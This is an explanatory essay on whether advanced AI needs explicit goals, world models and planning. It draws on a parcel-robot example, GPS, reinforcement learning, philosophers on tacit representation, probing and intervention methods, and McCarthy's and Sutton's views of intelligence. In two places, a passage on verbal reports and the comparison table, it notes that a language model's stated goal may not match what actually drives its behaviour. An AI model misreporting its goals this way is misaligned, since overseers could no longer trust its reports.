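# Does advanced machine intelligence need goals and a planning mechanism?

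## What are goals, world models and plans in a machine?

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long disagreed about what a machine must contain to act intelligently. Many hold that an advanced system needs goals, which describe the outcomes it should bring about, and a planning mechanism, which predicts what its possible actions would lead to and chooses among them to reach those goals. Others hold that intelligent behaviour can come from reactions, stored responses or learned prediction, and that a machine that works this way might contain no explicit goal or plan. The answer matters for how engineers build capable systems, what researchers should look for inside a trained neural network, and whether people could have advanced AI that does not pursue goals of its own.

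An *agent* is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Its *policy* is the rule, stored in any form, for choosing its next action based on what it has observed. A *goal* is a condition of the world that the system's behaviour tends to bring about; researchers dispute whether the system must also represent that condition internally. A *world model* is information inside the system that can be used to predict the results of possible actions. *Planning* means choosing actions by predicting the results of several candidates and comparing those results with a goal.

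### One robot, built twice

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a small building. The mail room opens onto a hall. The hall has doors to the library and the workshop, and the office is reached through the workshop. The robot can go through a door, pick up a parcel in the mail room and put it down anywhere. Its situation consists of the room it is in and whether it has a parcel, so the five rooms give ten possible situations.

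An engineer can write the policy as a table with one action for each situation. The middle column below is the policy for a robot that serves the library, and the right-hand column is the policy for one that serves the office.

| Situation | Parcels go to the library | Parcels go to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Mail room, no parcel | Pick up a parcel | Pick up a parcel |
| Mail room, with parcel | Go to the hall | Go to the hall |
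| Hall, with parcel | Go to the library | Go to the workshop |
| Library, with parcel | Put the parcel down | Go to the hall |
| Workshop, with parcel | Go to the hall | Go to the office |
| Office, with parcel | Go to the workshop | Put the parcel down |
| Any other room, no parcel (four situations) | Go one room closer to the mail room | Go one room closer to the mail room |

A robot that runs on the middle column alone has no entry for "address". It still repeatedly brings parcels to the library, so it has a goal in the behavioural sense. Whether the table also represents that goal depends on when information counts as explicit, and authors disagree on that.

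The engineer could instead give the robot three parts: a statement of the goal ("the parcel is in the library"), a list of what each action leads to in each room, and a search procedure. Before the robot moves, the procedure works out what each available action would lead to, then what the next actions would lead to, until it finds a situation that matches the goal. It returns a sequence of actions (pick up the parcel, go to the hall, go to the library, put the parcel down), and a person watching from the hall could not tell this robot from the first one.

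Now the address changes from the library to the office. The table-driven robot keeps delivering parcels to the library until someone rewrites four of its ten entries. For the planner, the engineer replaces one statement. The list of rooms and doors is still accurate, and the search finds a route through the workshop that nobody had to write down in advance. This flexibility requires computing time before each trip, and it depends on the list being accurate. If the route uses a door that builders have bricked up since the list was made, the robot will be blocked.

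It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that any robot which copes with a new address must be planning. The engineer could store both columns and have the robot read the label on each parcel to select one. That makes a *goal-conditioned policy*, a policy that receives a goal as an input and acts differently for different goals. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, builds this into the definition of a policy:

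*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *h*ₜ, *g* )

The action *a* at time *t* comes from a set of probabilities π that depend on *h*, the history of observations and actions so far, and on *g*, the task. The formula doesn't specify how the machine computes those probabilities, so a table, a trained network and a planner can all satisfy it. The two parcel robots behave differently only when a parcel has an address with no column in the table, such as a storeroom that opened last week. The robot that uses the table then has no entry to look up, but the planner can handle the address once one line is added to its list.

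Authors use some of these words more broadly. Zhu says the term "world model" is still ambiguous, because researchers apply it to learned simulators, video generators and models of how an environment changes, and one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. Zhu's own definition covers any learned representation of aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A network that continues a video of the hall would qualify, although it might not predict what would happen if the robot turned left instead of right. To choose between left and right, a planner needs a model that takes the action as an input and predicts its result.

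"Planning" has a wide sense too. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) applies the word to any algorithm that uses extra computation to improve predictions or behaviour without new data. In this sense, a robot that spends the night reworking a log of yesterday's trips is planning, even if it never compares possible routes. Planning can also be finished before the machine acts. A machine could search overnight for the best route from every room, write the first step of each route into a table, and act the next day only by looking up steps in that table, which contains no planner even though planning produced it.

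### Means-ends analysis

The General Problem Solver (GPS) was an early program with explicit goals, an explicit world model and explicit plans. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created it in 1957 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) is an early account of it. They wanted a single mechanism that could solve problems in a new field once someone had given it the knowledge specific to that field: how to describe a state, which actions exist, what each action changes, and what must be true before an action can apply.

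The mechanism is *means-ends analysis*. It runs in a loop:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and find a difference between them.
2. Pick an action that reduces this difference.
3. If the action can apply, apply it and return to step 1. If something blocks it, make removing the obstacle a subgoal, and run the same procedure on that.

Suppose the parcel robot is in the hall with an empty gripper, and the parcel is in the mail room, addressed to the office. The current state differs from the goal in the parcel's location, and carrying the parcel reduces that difference. The robot must be holding the parcel to carry it, so holding it becomes a subgoal. To pick it up, the robot must be in the mail room, so being there becomes a further subgoal. The robot can get there through the mail-room door, which nothing blocks. The program can now work back up through the subgoals and plan to go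 to the mail room, pick up the parcel and carry it towards the office. If the workshop door is shut, opening it becomes the next subgoal. The program does all of this using descriptions of the building, before the robot moves.

Means-ends analysis considers only actions relevant to the difference between the current state and the goal, whereas a blind search tries every action in turn. This saves a lot of work when the difference is a good guide to what to do next, but often it isn't. *Problems with GPS*, a page of teaching notes from the University of Texas, gives the example of chess, where the goal of checkmate doesn't help with the opening. According to the notes, GPS also had to keep a complete description of the world at each step, which restricted it to small problems, and it had trouble with several goals at once, such as climbing Everest and surviving.

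Subgoals can also interfere with the goals above them. Suppose the robot needs its only gripper to open the workshop door, which swings shut by itself. The robot puts the parcel down, opens the door, turns back for the parcel, and finds the door shut again. *Problems with GPS* lists such loops among the program's faults. GPS solved problems in several fields but was less useful than its makers had hoped.

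### Learning with and without a model

Engineers now usually train policies instead of writing them. In *reinforcement learning* a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that measures its success: for the parcel robot, perhaps 1 when it puts a parcel down at the right address and 0 otherwise. A *model-free* method improves behaviour directly from such trials. One standard version stores a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each situation *s* and action *a*, an estimate of the reward still to come, and corrects it after every move:

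*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received and *s*′ the new situation; "max" picks out the best next action *a*′; α sets the size of the correction, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The estimate for putting a parcel down in the library rises first, then the estimate for entering the library with a parcel, and so on back to the mail room. A robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate will eventually behave like the hand-written table. A *model-based* method uses a component that predicts the results of actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes some methods that plan with this component and others that use it to speed up the learning of a model-free policy. It warns that errors in a learned model do particular damage inside an optimisation.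 In the parcel building, for example, a search for the shortest route will favour a shortcut that exists only in the model.

These two labels describe how engineers set up the training, but they do not determine what the trained system contains. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) discusses an "implicit" variety in which one end-to-end training process replaces separate steps for learning a model and planning with it. Zhu adds that a policy often has to capture relevant aspects of its environment implicitly to make good decisions.

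Psychologists have run the change-of-address test on animals. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson reported an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever, handed out pellets freely and gave some of the rats injections that caused nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. When the lever came back, now disconnected, these rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although illness had never followed a press. Most researchers take this as a sign that the rats combined two pieces of knowledge, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad, though some psychologists dispute it. Adams found in 1982 that the nausea treatment sharply reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but made little difference after 500. With practice, control of lever pressing seems to have shifted from something like the planner to something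 like the table.

### Four meanings of "necessary"

People who say advanced AI needs goals or planning may mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

For some people, intelligence requires goals by definition. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence in terms of the ability to achieve goals, and anyone who accepts this will deny that a machine without goals is intelligent, however well it performs. No experiment could refute this claim. It also implies nothing about how the machine works, since the table-driven robot achieves the goal of getting parcels to the library.

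A bolder claim is that nothing could behave like an intelligent agent across the full range of circumstances without containing the thing in question. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, even if it is wildly impractical. In the five-room building, the lookup table is already a counterexample for planning, because it reproduces every delivery the planner makes. For a larger building, a critic can always imagine a larger table.

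This is why size and running time matter. Suppose the building has 100 rooms and 150 doors, each door can be open or shut, and the robot's sensors report the condition of all of them. There are now 200 × 2¹⁵⁰ situations, more than 10⁴⁷, and nobody could store a table with a row for each. A planner needs the list of doors and time to search it. The number of situations rules out the full table, but it does not show that a robot of feasible size must plan, because engineers can use other designs. For example, if the robot can open doors and someone paints a coloured line on the floor for each address, a very short rule will deliver every parcel without a map.

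The remaining claim is a forecast that training, as engineers actually do it, will produce planners. Someone can accept this while granting that a compact machine without planning is possible. Training might instead produce memorised routes, even where a planner would work better. To find out, researchers have to look inside trained networks and test them in circumstances that their training did not cover. It would help to know that no system of practical size can show some behaviour without a world model, because any trained system with that behaviour would then have to contain one. But finding world models in a thousand trained networks would not prove that the behaviour is impossible without them.

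Each of the four claims can be made about goals, world models or planning, and the parcel robot shows why these should be considered separately. The table-driven robot has a goal in the behavioural sense but does no planning. A program that simulates the building and predicts where any move would lead has a world model but delivers no parcels. A robot could also have an accurate map and use it only to report its position, while a table chooses its moves. Planning requires both a world model and a goal, because a planner must predict results and compare them with what it is trying to achieve. An argument that advanced AI must plan is therefore also an argument that it must have goals and a world model, but a proof that it must contain a world model does not show that it uses the model to plan.

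## When is a goal or a piece of knowledge explicit?

The table that sends parcels to the library has no entry for an address, yet parcels keep arriving there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a similar puzzle about a chess program. The designer of a rival program had told him what was wrong with it: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because opponents could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

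Dennett accepted the designer's description because it predicted what the program would do. In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) agreed that such descriptions are common and useful, but asked how they relate to what is inside the machine. He called what the chess program has *inexplicit information*, meaning information that a system has even though no state inside it has that content. The information may be false, as it is here if moving the queen early is bad chess.

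Cummins looks for explicit content in the running system, not in the program's text. Suppose a chess program has a rule that, in certain circumstances, constructs the goal of deploying whichever piece has the highest rating. The rule doesn't mention the queen, but the queen has the highest rating early in the game. If those circumstances arise then, the running system constructs the goal "deploy the queen", an explicit goal that no programmer wrote. Cummins calls this case boring, but it means someone who searches only the source code for unwanted goals could miss one.

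### Information without a symbol

A program that never constructs the goal at all is harder to explain. The information may lie in the order in which the program does things, which programmers routinely rely on. Cummins imagines a program that finds faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Its memory doesn't contain "the power supply is OK" and doesn't need to, because the program reaches the instruction to check the capacitors only if the power supply is working.

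A habit of bringing the queen out early could arise in the same way. Suppose a programmer tries to keep the queen at home by having a chess program consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well. But the scoring routine is suited to the later stages of a game and favors aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening. The other pieces' moves therefore score badly early on, and the program turns to the queen.

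Alternatively, some of the information may be outside the machine. Cummins imagines writing directions from your house to his, using only left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. His location is not explicit in the directions. If he also gave you directions to Paul's house, you couldn't tell whether he and Paul live in the same place without following both sets or tracing them on a detailed map. Yet his directions do carry information about where his house is, since you could fairly complain if they led you to the bus depot. The rest of the information is in the layout of the streets.

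A chess program can appear to have a goal that depends on its opponent. The program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit this until only the queen can protect its knights, so the program brings its queen out early in game after game, although nothing in the program concerns the queen. Cummins says that the goal is really the opponent's. A parcel robot that stores turns instead of room names would depend on its building in the same way. If builders swapped the library and the workshop overnight, the robot would deliver every parcel to the workshop the next morning, with its memory unchanged.

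In the simplest case, the program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", and the machine executes it. Cummins denies that even this machine believes it should deploy its queen early, because he distinguishes executing a rule from representing it.

### The plug and the saw

Cummins introduces an imaginary program called FIXIT that diagnoses broken appliances. It consists of rules that pair a condition with an action. Whenever something in the program's working memory matches a condition, the program performs the action. One rule, which captures what an expert does, is:

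(R) If the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in.

Most people who aren't experts have a goal, which is to start the appliance, and a belief:

(B) If the appliance isn't plugged in, it won't start.

They have to use the goal and the belief to infer that they should check the plug. This is means-ends analysis, the method GPS used. A system that works from (B) will usually be slower than one that works from (R), and it will make different kinds of mistakes.

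The belief (B) also helps with goals that (R) doesn't cover. Suppose someone wants to make sure an electric saw will *not* start while they change its blade. From (B) and this new goal, they can infer that they should unplug the saw. Rule (R) doesn't help, because it applies only when an appliance fails to start. The belief can serve many goals because it doesn't contain any of them, whereas (R) is useful only for the purpose its author had in mind. The planning robot's list of rooms and doors differs from the table-driven robot's entries in the same way.

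Researchers in AI once argued about whether to store knowledge as procedures, like (R), or as declarative statements, like (B). They concluded that the choice depended on what was convenient for the program at hand, and in 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his colleagues never to discuss it again. Cummins thinks they missed that (R) and (B) are different pieces of knowledge, not one piece in two formats. A system with (B) in memory has to figure out what to do, which a system with (R) already knows.

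A system can also have (R) either in its memory, where other parts of the system can read it, or as an instruction that it executes. The queen program has its rule only as an instruction. According to Cummins, it represents the rule no more than a rubber band represents "if pulled, then stretch". The rule is evidence of what the programmer believed, but not of what the machine believes. The program does represent the positions of the pieces and that the game is at an early stage, because it builds and stores a description of the game and uses it to choose moves.

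Cummins uses this to derive necessary conditions for knowledge or belief proper, though he doesn't claim that they are sufficient. The system must contain a representation of the world while it runs, be able to use it as a premise in reasoning, and be able to reject it in response to evidence. These conditions must be adapted for goals, because evidence can show that a belief is false but not that a goal is. A reasonable version is that the goal must exist as a state while the system runs and the system must be able to infer actions from it. The planning robot's goal, "the parcel is in the library", meets this condition, but Rule (R) doesn't, although it produces sensible behaviour. Cummins concludes that systems built from such rules can have an expert's skill without the knowledge that experts typically have.

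The philosopher Paul Skokowski argues that the machine in the queen example could not exist, because a computer must interpret and implement its program, and these processes produce explicit representations of the content that Cummins calls inexplicit. Cummins anticipated part of this objection. He grants that the queen rule may be on a disk, but says that it is there for the interpreter, the software that reads and runs the program, and not for the chess player. This reply works only if we can treat the interpreter and the chess player as separate systems when they share a computer. The reply is stronger for a device with the rule wired into its circuits, where nothing reads the rule as text. A trained neural network is closer to the wired device, because its software contains instructions to multiply and add numbers but none about queens.

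No machine could have all its rules in explicit form. A rule in memory does nothing until some part of the machine acts on it. If that part worked by consulting another stored rule, something would have to act on that rule too, and so on without end. Some part of the machine must therefore act without consulting a stored rule, because of how it works. This is also true of planners. The parcel planner has an explicit statement of where the parcel should go, but its tendency to bring about whatever the statement describes is part of the search procedure it executes.

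### What could count as explicit?

Cummins's account is one of several. The others differ on whether explicitness depends on how a system stores information, how the system uses it, or whether the system can report it.

Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, traces what he calls the classical view to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. On this view, a system represents something explicitly when it contains a physical symbol with that content, much as a page contains a word, and the symbol's form affects what happens next. Fodor also claimed: "No intentional causation without explicit representation". If he is right, a goal can cause behaviour only if the system contains a symbol for it, so every machine that acts *because of* its goals has explicit goals.

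Steiner thinks this gets brains wrong. The strengths of the connections between neurons store a lot of background knowledge and influence what a person thinks next, but each connection helps store many pieces of knowledge, and no piece has its own symbol. He proposes a weaker definition, by which a piece of content is explicit in a system at a given time if the system then contains a distinct structure whose function is to carry that content. The structure doesn't need a grammar or a sharp boundary, and it can share neurons with other structures. Two pieces of content fail the test only if exactly the same activity carries both, because then neither has a structure of its own. By this definition, a pattern of activation in a neural network can be explicit. Knowledge spread through the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, usually isn't explicit, but it still affects behaviour.

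The cognitive scientist David Kirsh argues in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) that the less computation a system needs to extract a piece of information, the more explicit that information is. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but most people have to do some arithmetic before they can use the phrase. Similarly, a parcel label that reads "library" is explicit for the robot, but if the label reads "same place as Tuesday's second parcel", the robot has to search a log. Explicitness is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the user as well as on the format. Someone who has memorised the powers of five can work out "the fifth root of 3125" almost at once. The philosopher Andy Clark, who defends a similar view, adds that the system should be able to use the information in many different ways.

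Steiner objects that this confuses the presence of information with access to it. Early vision seems to contain distinct states that stand for things in the scene, although the rest of the mind cannot consult them freely. It would be odd to deny that these states are explicit just because their uses are so limited. He adds that easy access doesn't distinguish a memory someone is using now from one they could recall if asked. These are good reasons to treat presence and access as separate questions, but access matters more for planning. If a robot contains a goal that its search procedure cannot read, the goal cannot help the robot choose a route.

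Psychologists have usually used a different definition, in which knowledge is explicit if a person can bring it to mind and put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. A cook who flips an egg without breaking it, for example, responds to the feel of the spatula in ways that can't be written in a recipe. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly argued that speakers of a language must in some sense know its grammatical rules, though few could state them or even recognise them if someone else did. Both called such knowledge *tacit* and held that it causes behaviour. The psychologist Arthur Reber later trained people to recognise strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar. They could then classify new strings consistently without being able to state the rule.

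Being able to state a goal or a piece of knowledge is a poor test of whether a machine contains it. A system without language can fail the test even if it has the goal or knowledge. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment could not say that they no longer wanted pellets, but they pressed the lever less. A language model may pass too easily, because it can state a goal fluently whether or not anything corresponding to that statement controls what it does. The test is too narrow even for people, because someone who hears a noise may be able to show exactly where it came from only by pointing.

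Dennett divided representations into explicit, implicit and tacit, a division that *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) explains and extends. An explicit representation is a physical object in the system, such as a word or a picture, that the system can interpret and use. An implicit representation is whatever the explicit ones logically imply. If a system explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears, it implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it has never drawn that conclusion. Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. It gives 4 as the answer to 2 + 2 without looking up a stored fact or rule, because engineers designed its circuits to behave in accordance with arithmetic.

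The robot that delivers to the library can illustrate explicit, implicit and tacit representation. Its table explicitly represents which action to take in each situation. The table and a plan of the building together imply that every parcel ends up in the library, so by Dennett's definition a robot that stored both would represent this result implicitly, even though it would have no way to work it out. A robot with the same moves wired into its circuits would represent how to reach the library only tacitly.

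Spitzer argues that a tacit representation is more than the way a device happens to work. He uses a definition from the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom a state represents something only if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so, a function that design, learning or natural selection can provide. Engineers gave the calculator's circuits the function of doing arithmetic, so Spitzer counts them as representations. But this argument relies on an everyday sense of "information", in which knowing how to do something counts as having information about how to do it. Cummins would describe the same circuits as executing rules they don't represent. He and Spitzer could agree on every fact about the calculator and still disagree about whether to use the word "representation" for its circuits.

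### Between a stated rule and a coincidence

Neural networks make this harder because no one can read their rules, if they have any. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990 that a system can have *tacit knowledge* of a rule, which requires more than behaving as if it followed the rule but less than containing a statement of it. He uses "tacit" more strictly than Dennett does, and his test doesn't depend on whether the system can report what it knows. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies Davies's account to language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

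Her example of mere conformity is a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour fits the rule that pointed ears mean a cat and floppy ears mean a dog, but it fits a rule about slitted and round pupils equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine had made a similar complaint about Chomsky's grammars. He asked what makes one set of rules the one speakers actually follow, if many sets describe what they do and they cannot state any of them.

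Davies's answer is that the rule must correspond to something in how the system works. Suppose a network completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It answers "Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is located in", to "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and to many similar prompts. Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge of the fact behind these answers:

- The inputs and outputs must have meanings. Sentences and city names clearly do.
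- The answers that depend on one fact must have a common cause inside the network. Davies calls this *causal systematicity*. One mechanism should be at work in all the Eiffel Tower answers, and another in the answers about the Brandenburg Gate.
- The inputs that concern this fact must share some physical property that sets the common mechanism in motion.

A network that had memorised every sentence separately would fail the second condition, even if it gave exactly the same answers. Editing the network's internals can distinguish the two cases, because a change to a common mechanism should alter every answer about the Eiffel Tower, whereas a change to one memorised sentence should alter only that sentence.

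In the parcel robot that uses only the library column, no single part of the table is responsible for the tendency to go to the library, so a new address means rewriting several entries. The planner has one such part, the statement of the goal. The robot with two columns falls between these two. It doesn't plan, but the component that reads the parcel's label affects every move that depends on the address. On Davies's criterion, this robot could therefore know the address tacitly, even though its routes come from a table.

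Davies thought that neural networks would fail his third condition. A network represents the word "coffee" by activity spread over many units, and this activity differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing guarantees that they trigger the same mechanism. Budding replies that modern language models need only a weaker version of the condition. They turn words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings, and she argues that this is enough to send related sentences through the same processing. But a network could still process similar inputs through different mechanisms, so her case depends on evidence from inside the network.

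For this she turns to experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. Meng's team corrupted the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, until it no longer gave the right answer. They then restored activations step by step to find which ones brought the answer back. These were mainly in the middle layers, in components that seemed to retrieve facts about the subject of the sentence. The team also edited the weights of one such component to change a single fact. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the network also changed its answers to rephrased questions, and it produced text in which someone walking to the tower passes the Brandenburg Gate. Most unrelated answers stayed the same.

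This is roughly what Davies's account predicts for a common cause, and Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to rephrased questions, and some altered facts that should not have changed. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places could work about as well as edits in the places the restoration test had picked out. The fact may be spread over several layers, or the network may hold spare copies of it. A successful edit is good evidence that it changed something the network uses, but weaker evidence that the fact was stored in the edited component. The experiments concern facts about the world, so they don't show that a language model has a goal, let alone that one common mechanism guides its actions towards that goal.

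Budding also notes that "tacit" might describe only the limits of what researchers know. If someone finds the mechanism for a grammatical rule inside a network and can explain what it does, one could argue that the network represented the rule explicitly all along and people lacked the tools to read it. Under this usage, better tools could turn tacit goals into explicit ones without changing the machine.

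### What probes and interventions can establish

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read specific information from a network's activations. Suppose a neural network controls a parcel robot. A researcher could record the activations on thousands of trips, label each record with the parcel's address, and train a probe on some of the records. If the probe then predicts the address accurately on the remaining trips, the activations contain information about the address in a form the probe can extract.

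A large probe could compute much of the answer itself, for instance by taking the robot's location and last few moves and calculating where it is probably heading. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and check how well the same probe does on an untrained network or with shuffled labels. Using a simple probe resembles applying Kirsh's criterion, because success shows that little computation is needed to extract the information. But it shows this only for the researcher's probe, and the rest of the network might be unable to use the information or might ignore it.

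A small calculation shows how information can be readable and go unused. Suppose the robot turns left or right according to a score, which it computes by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding the results. Write *h* for the list of activations, *w* for the list of weights, and *w* · *h* for the score. Suppose also that whether the lights are on shifts the activations in a particular direction *v*, because the camera image is brighter. A probe can easily learn to detect this shift. If the shift has size *c*, the score becomes:

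*w* · ( *h* + *c* *v* ) = *w* · *h* + *c* ( *w* · *v* )

When *w* · *v* is zero, the last term disappears, and the robot turns the same way however large the shift is. The lights are then perfectly readable but don't affect the choice. This can easily happen in training, because the camera supplies the information whether or not the task requires it. A network that doesn't use it loses no reward, so training may never remove the information.

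An *intervention* changes the network's activations to test whether they cause its behaviour. Suppose the probe finds one pattern that goes with library parcels and another that goes with office parcels. While the robot carries a library parcel through the hall, a researcher can replace the library pattern with the office pattern and watch where the robot goes. If it turns towards the workshop, the pattern affects its behaviour. But the pattern might stand only for "turn towards the workshop", not for the office as a destination, so the researcher should repeat the test from other rooms. If the robot takes the right route to the office from each of them and puts the parcel down there, the pattern works as a goal for the robot. Even this doesn't show that the robot plans, because the robot with two columns in its table would behave the same way.

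Failed interventions are harder to interpret. The robot might carry on to the library even though the altered pattern normally helps guide it, because the network holds a second copy of the address. Positive results can mislead too. The same activations are often used in several computations, so the change may have disturbed something other than the address. A large enough change can also put the network into a state that would never occur on a real trip. Researchers can guard against this by checking that the robot changes its destination but still opens doors, avoids people and picks up parcels as before.

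Neither method gives a complete inventory of what a network contains. Some researchers have proposed making models safe by listing all their *features*, readable patterns that each stand for one thing, and checking each feature. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that strong versions of the assumption behind this plan are probably untrue. Cummins's examples give one reason for doubt. The order of the circuit checker's steps gives it the information that the power supply works, and the directions to his house depend on the streets. A list of stored contents would include neither, even if every item were correct.

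### Four systems, six criteria

The table applies each criterion only to the goals of four systems, not to anything else they represent. The first is a thermostat with its dial set to 20 degrees. The second is a chess engine that searches through possible moves to win. The third is a chess network that also wins games, but chooses a move directly from the position, with no built-in search. The fourth is a language model that has been given the written task "find the cheapest train to Leeds".

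| Is the goal explicit if… | Thermostat | Chess engine with search | Chess network without search | Language model with a written task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the behaviour tends to bring it about? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, when it does the task |
| a distinct structure has the function of carrying it? | Yes, the position of the dial | Depends on the code: winning may be stored data or just an instruction | Unknown until someone finds one | Yes, the words of the task |
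| the system can use it with little computation? | Yes, but only to switch the heating | Yes, to score a finished game | Unknown | Yes, if the wording is plain |
| the system can infer actions from it? | No | Yes, if the goal is stored as data | Unknown; the design doesn't provide for it | Often, at least in the reasoning it writes |
| the system can report it in words? | No | No | No | Yes, but the report may not match what drives its behaviour |
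| it is a common cause of the behaviour that serves it? | Yes, turning the dial shifts every switching point | Yes, reversing the scores makes the engine play to lose | Unknown; requires interventions | Yes for the words; unknown for any single pattern inside |

Whether advanced AI needs explicit goals depends on the definition of "explicit". If behaving as though it has a goal is enough, the claim is trivially true, because any machine that reliably achieves something difficult meets that standard. If the machine must be able to report its goal, the claim is false, because chess engines play far better than any human but cannot report their goals.

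If a goal counts as explicit only when it is stored as a distinct structure, then winning at chess doesn't require an explicit goal, even for a program that plans every move. An engineer could store "win the game" as data that the search reads, or could write the preference for winning directly into the code that compares moves. Both engines would play the same games, but only the first would have an explicit goal.

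The two engines are alike by Davies's common-cause criterion, since reversing the preference for winning would change how either one plays. A counterexample would have to resemble the parcel table, with many separate responses that all happen to serve one goal but share no mechanism. Nobody could write out such a table for chess, but training might have produced something similar in the chess network. Only interventions could show whether it has.

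## Is having goals part of what intelligence means?

The claim that intelligence requires goals may be about what the word means. People who define it that way usually cite the computer scientist John McCarthy, whose *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes strength, money and luck, so a stronger motor may help a robot deliver more parcels without making it more intelligent.

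McCarthy thought intelligence came in several kinds and in degrees, so he didn't expect a yes or no answer to whether a particular machine is intelligent. He also admitted that nobody could yet characterise in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent, so his definition doesn't specify a procedure. He lists planning as one of twelve branches of AI, alongside pattern recognition and learning from experience. Another branch is "logical AI", in which a program stores its goals as sentences in a logical language and infers what to do from them. Such goals are highly explicit, but McCarthy presents logical AI as one way to build AI, not as part of what intelligence is.

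### Sutton's case against language models

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and received the 2024 Turing Award, uses McCarthy's definition to argue that large language models lack something essential. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, he said that a machine without goals is "just a behaving system".

Sutton argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a program can check its predictions about which actions are good against what happens. A language model learns from examples of what a person said in a given situation, and gets no feedback on whether saying it was a good idea. He concluded that these models have no "ground truth" and therefore cannot have knowledge.

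This argument is stronger for actions than for knowledge. Sutton himself pointed out that a prediction about the world can be checked against what happens next, which provides ground truth without any reward. For example, a weather model's rain forecast can be wrong even though the model has no goals. Sutton also says that language models predict what people would say about the world rather than the world itself, but that is a separate dispute about world models.

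Patel suggested that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Sutton replied that this isn't a "substantive goal", because predicting the tokens that arrive doesn't influence them. Patel conceded that it isn't a goal about the external world.

Sutton's reply describes training on existing text well, since the model's guesses can't change the next word of a book. It is less convincing once people use the model, because each token the model writes becomes part of the text it continues, and a reader may act on the result. Just before this exchange, Sutton had described the next token as an action, the thing the model should say, not a prediction of how the world will respond. If tokens are actions, they can have effects and could serve a goal.

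Patel gave a better example, a model that had performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to standard planning, because the consequences of each step follow from known rules, whereas a system has to learn how the physical world works. But he granted that in mathematics such systems can have the goal of finding a proof and are "in some way given that goal". *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) lists mathematical reasoning among the abilities that language models have learned through reinforcement learning. When trainers reward correct answers, there is a right thing to say by Sutton's own standard, so his argument is strongest against a model that has only learned to predict text.

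Sutton still described having a goal as a "central part of intelligence" in 2026, on the investment firm Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He praised language models as a scientific breakthrough but estimated that language makes up only 20 or 25 per cent of intelligence. Much of his criticism was that a model's weights stay the same while people use it, so it stops learning. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from experience. He also agreed with a host that a machine must be able to plan and imagine, as people had to before they launched a rocket. That claim is about what some achievements require, and it doesn't follow from McCarthy's definition.

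### When does a system have a goal?

McCarthy's definition doesn't explain what it takes to have a goal. Sutton's note *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016) proposes that a system achieves goals if it is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". A homeowner does best to think of a thermostat as keeping the house at a constant temperature, but a repairman has to know how it works, so for him, Sutton says, it has no goal. Similarly, a weak player can best predict a chess program by assuming that its goal is to win, while its programmer may do better by thinking about the code.

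Sutton takes this idea from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can calculate from its physics, rely on its design, or take what Dennett called the *intentional stance*, which means assuming it has certain beliefs and goals and expecting it to do whatever would serve those goals if those beliefs were true. The designer who said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early" was taking this stance.

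The 2016 definition requires goals, but it doesn't require explicit ones or a planner. The table-driven parcel robot qualifies, because someone waiting for parcels in the library can predict its behavior well from the outcome it brings about.

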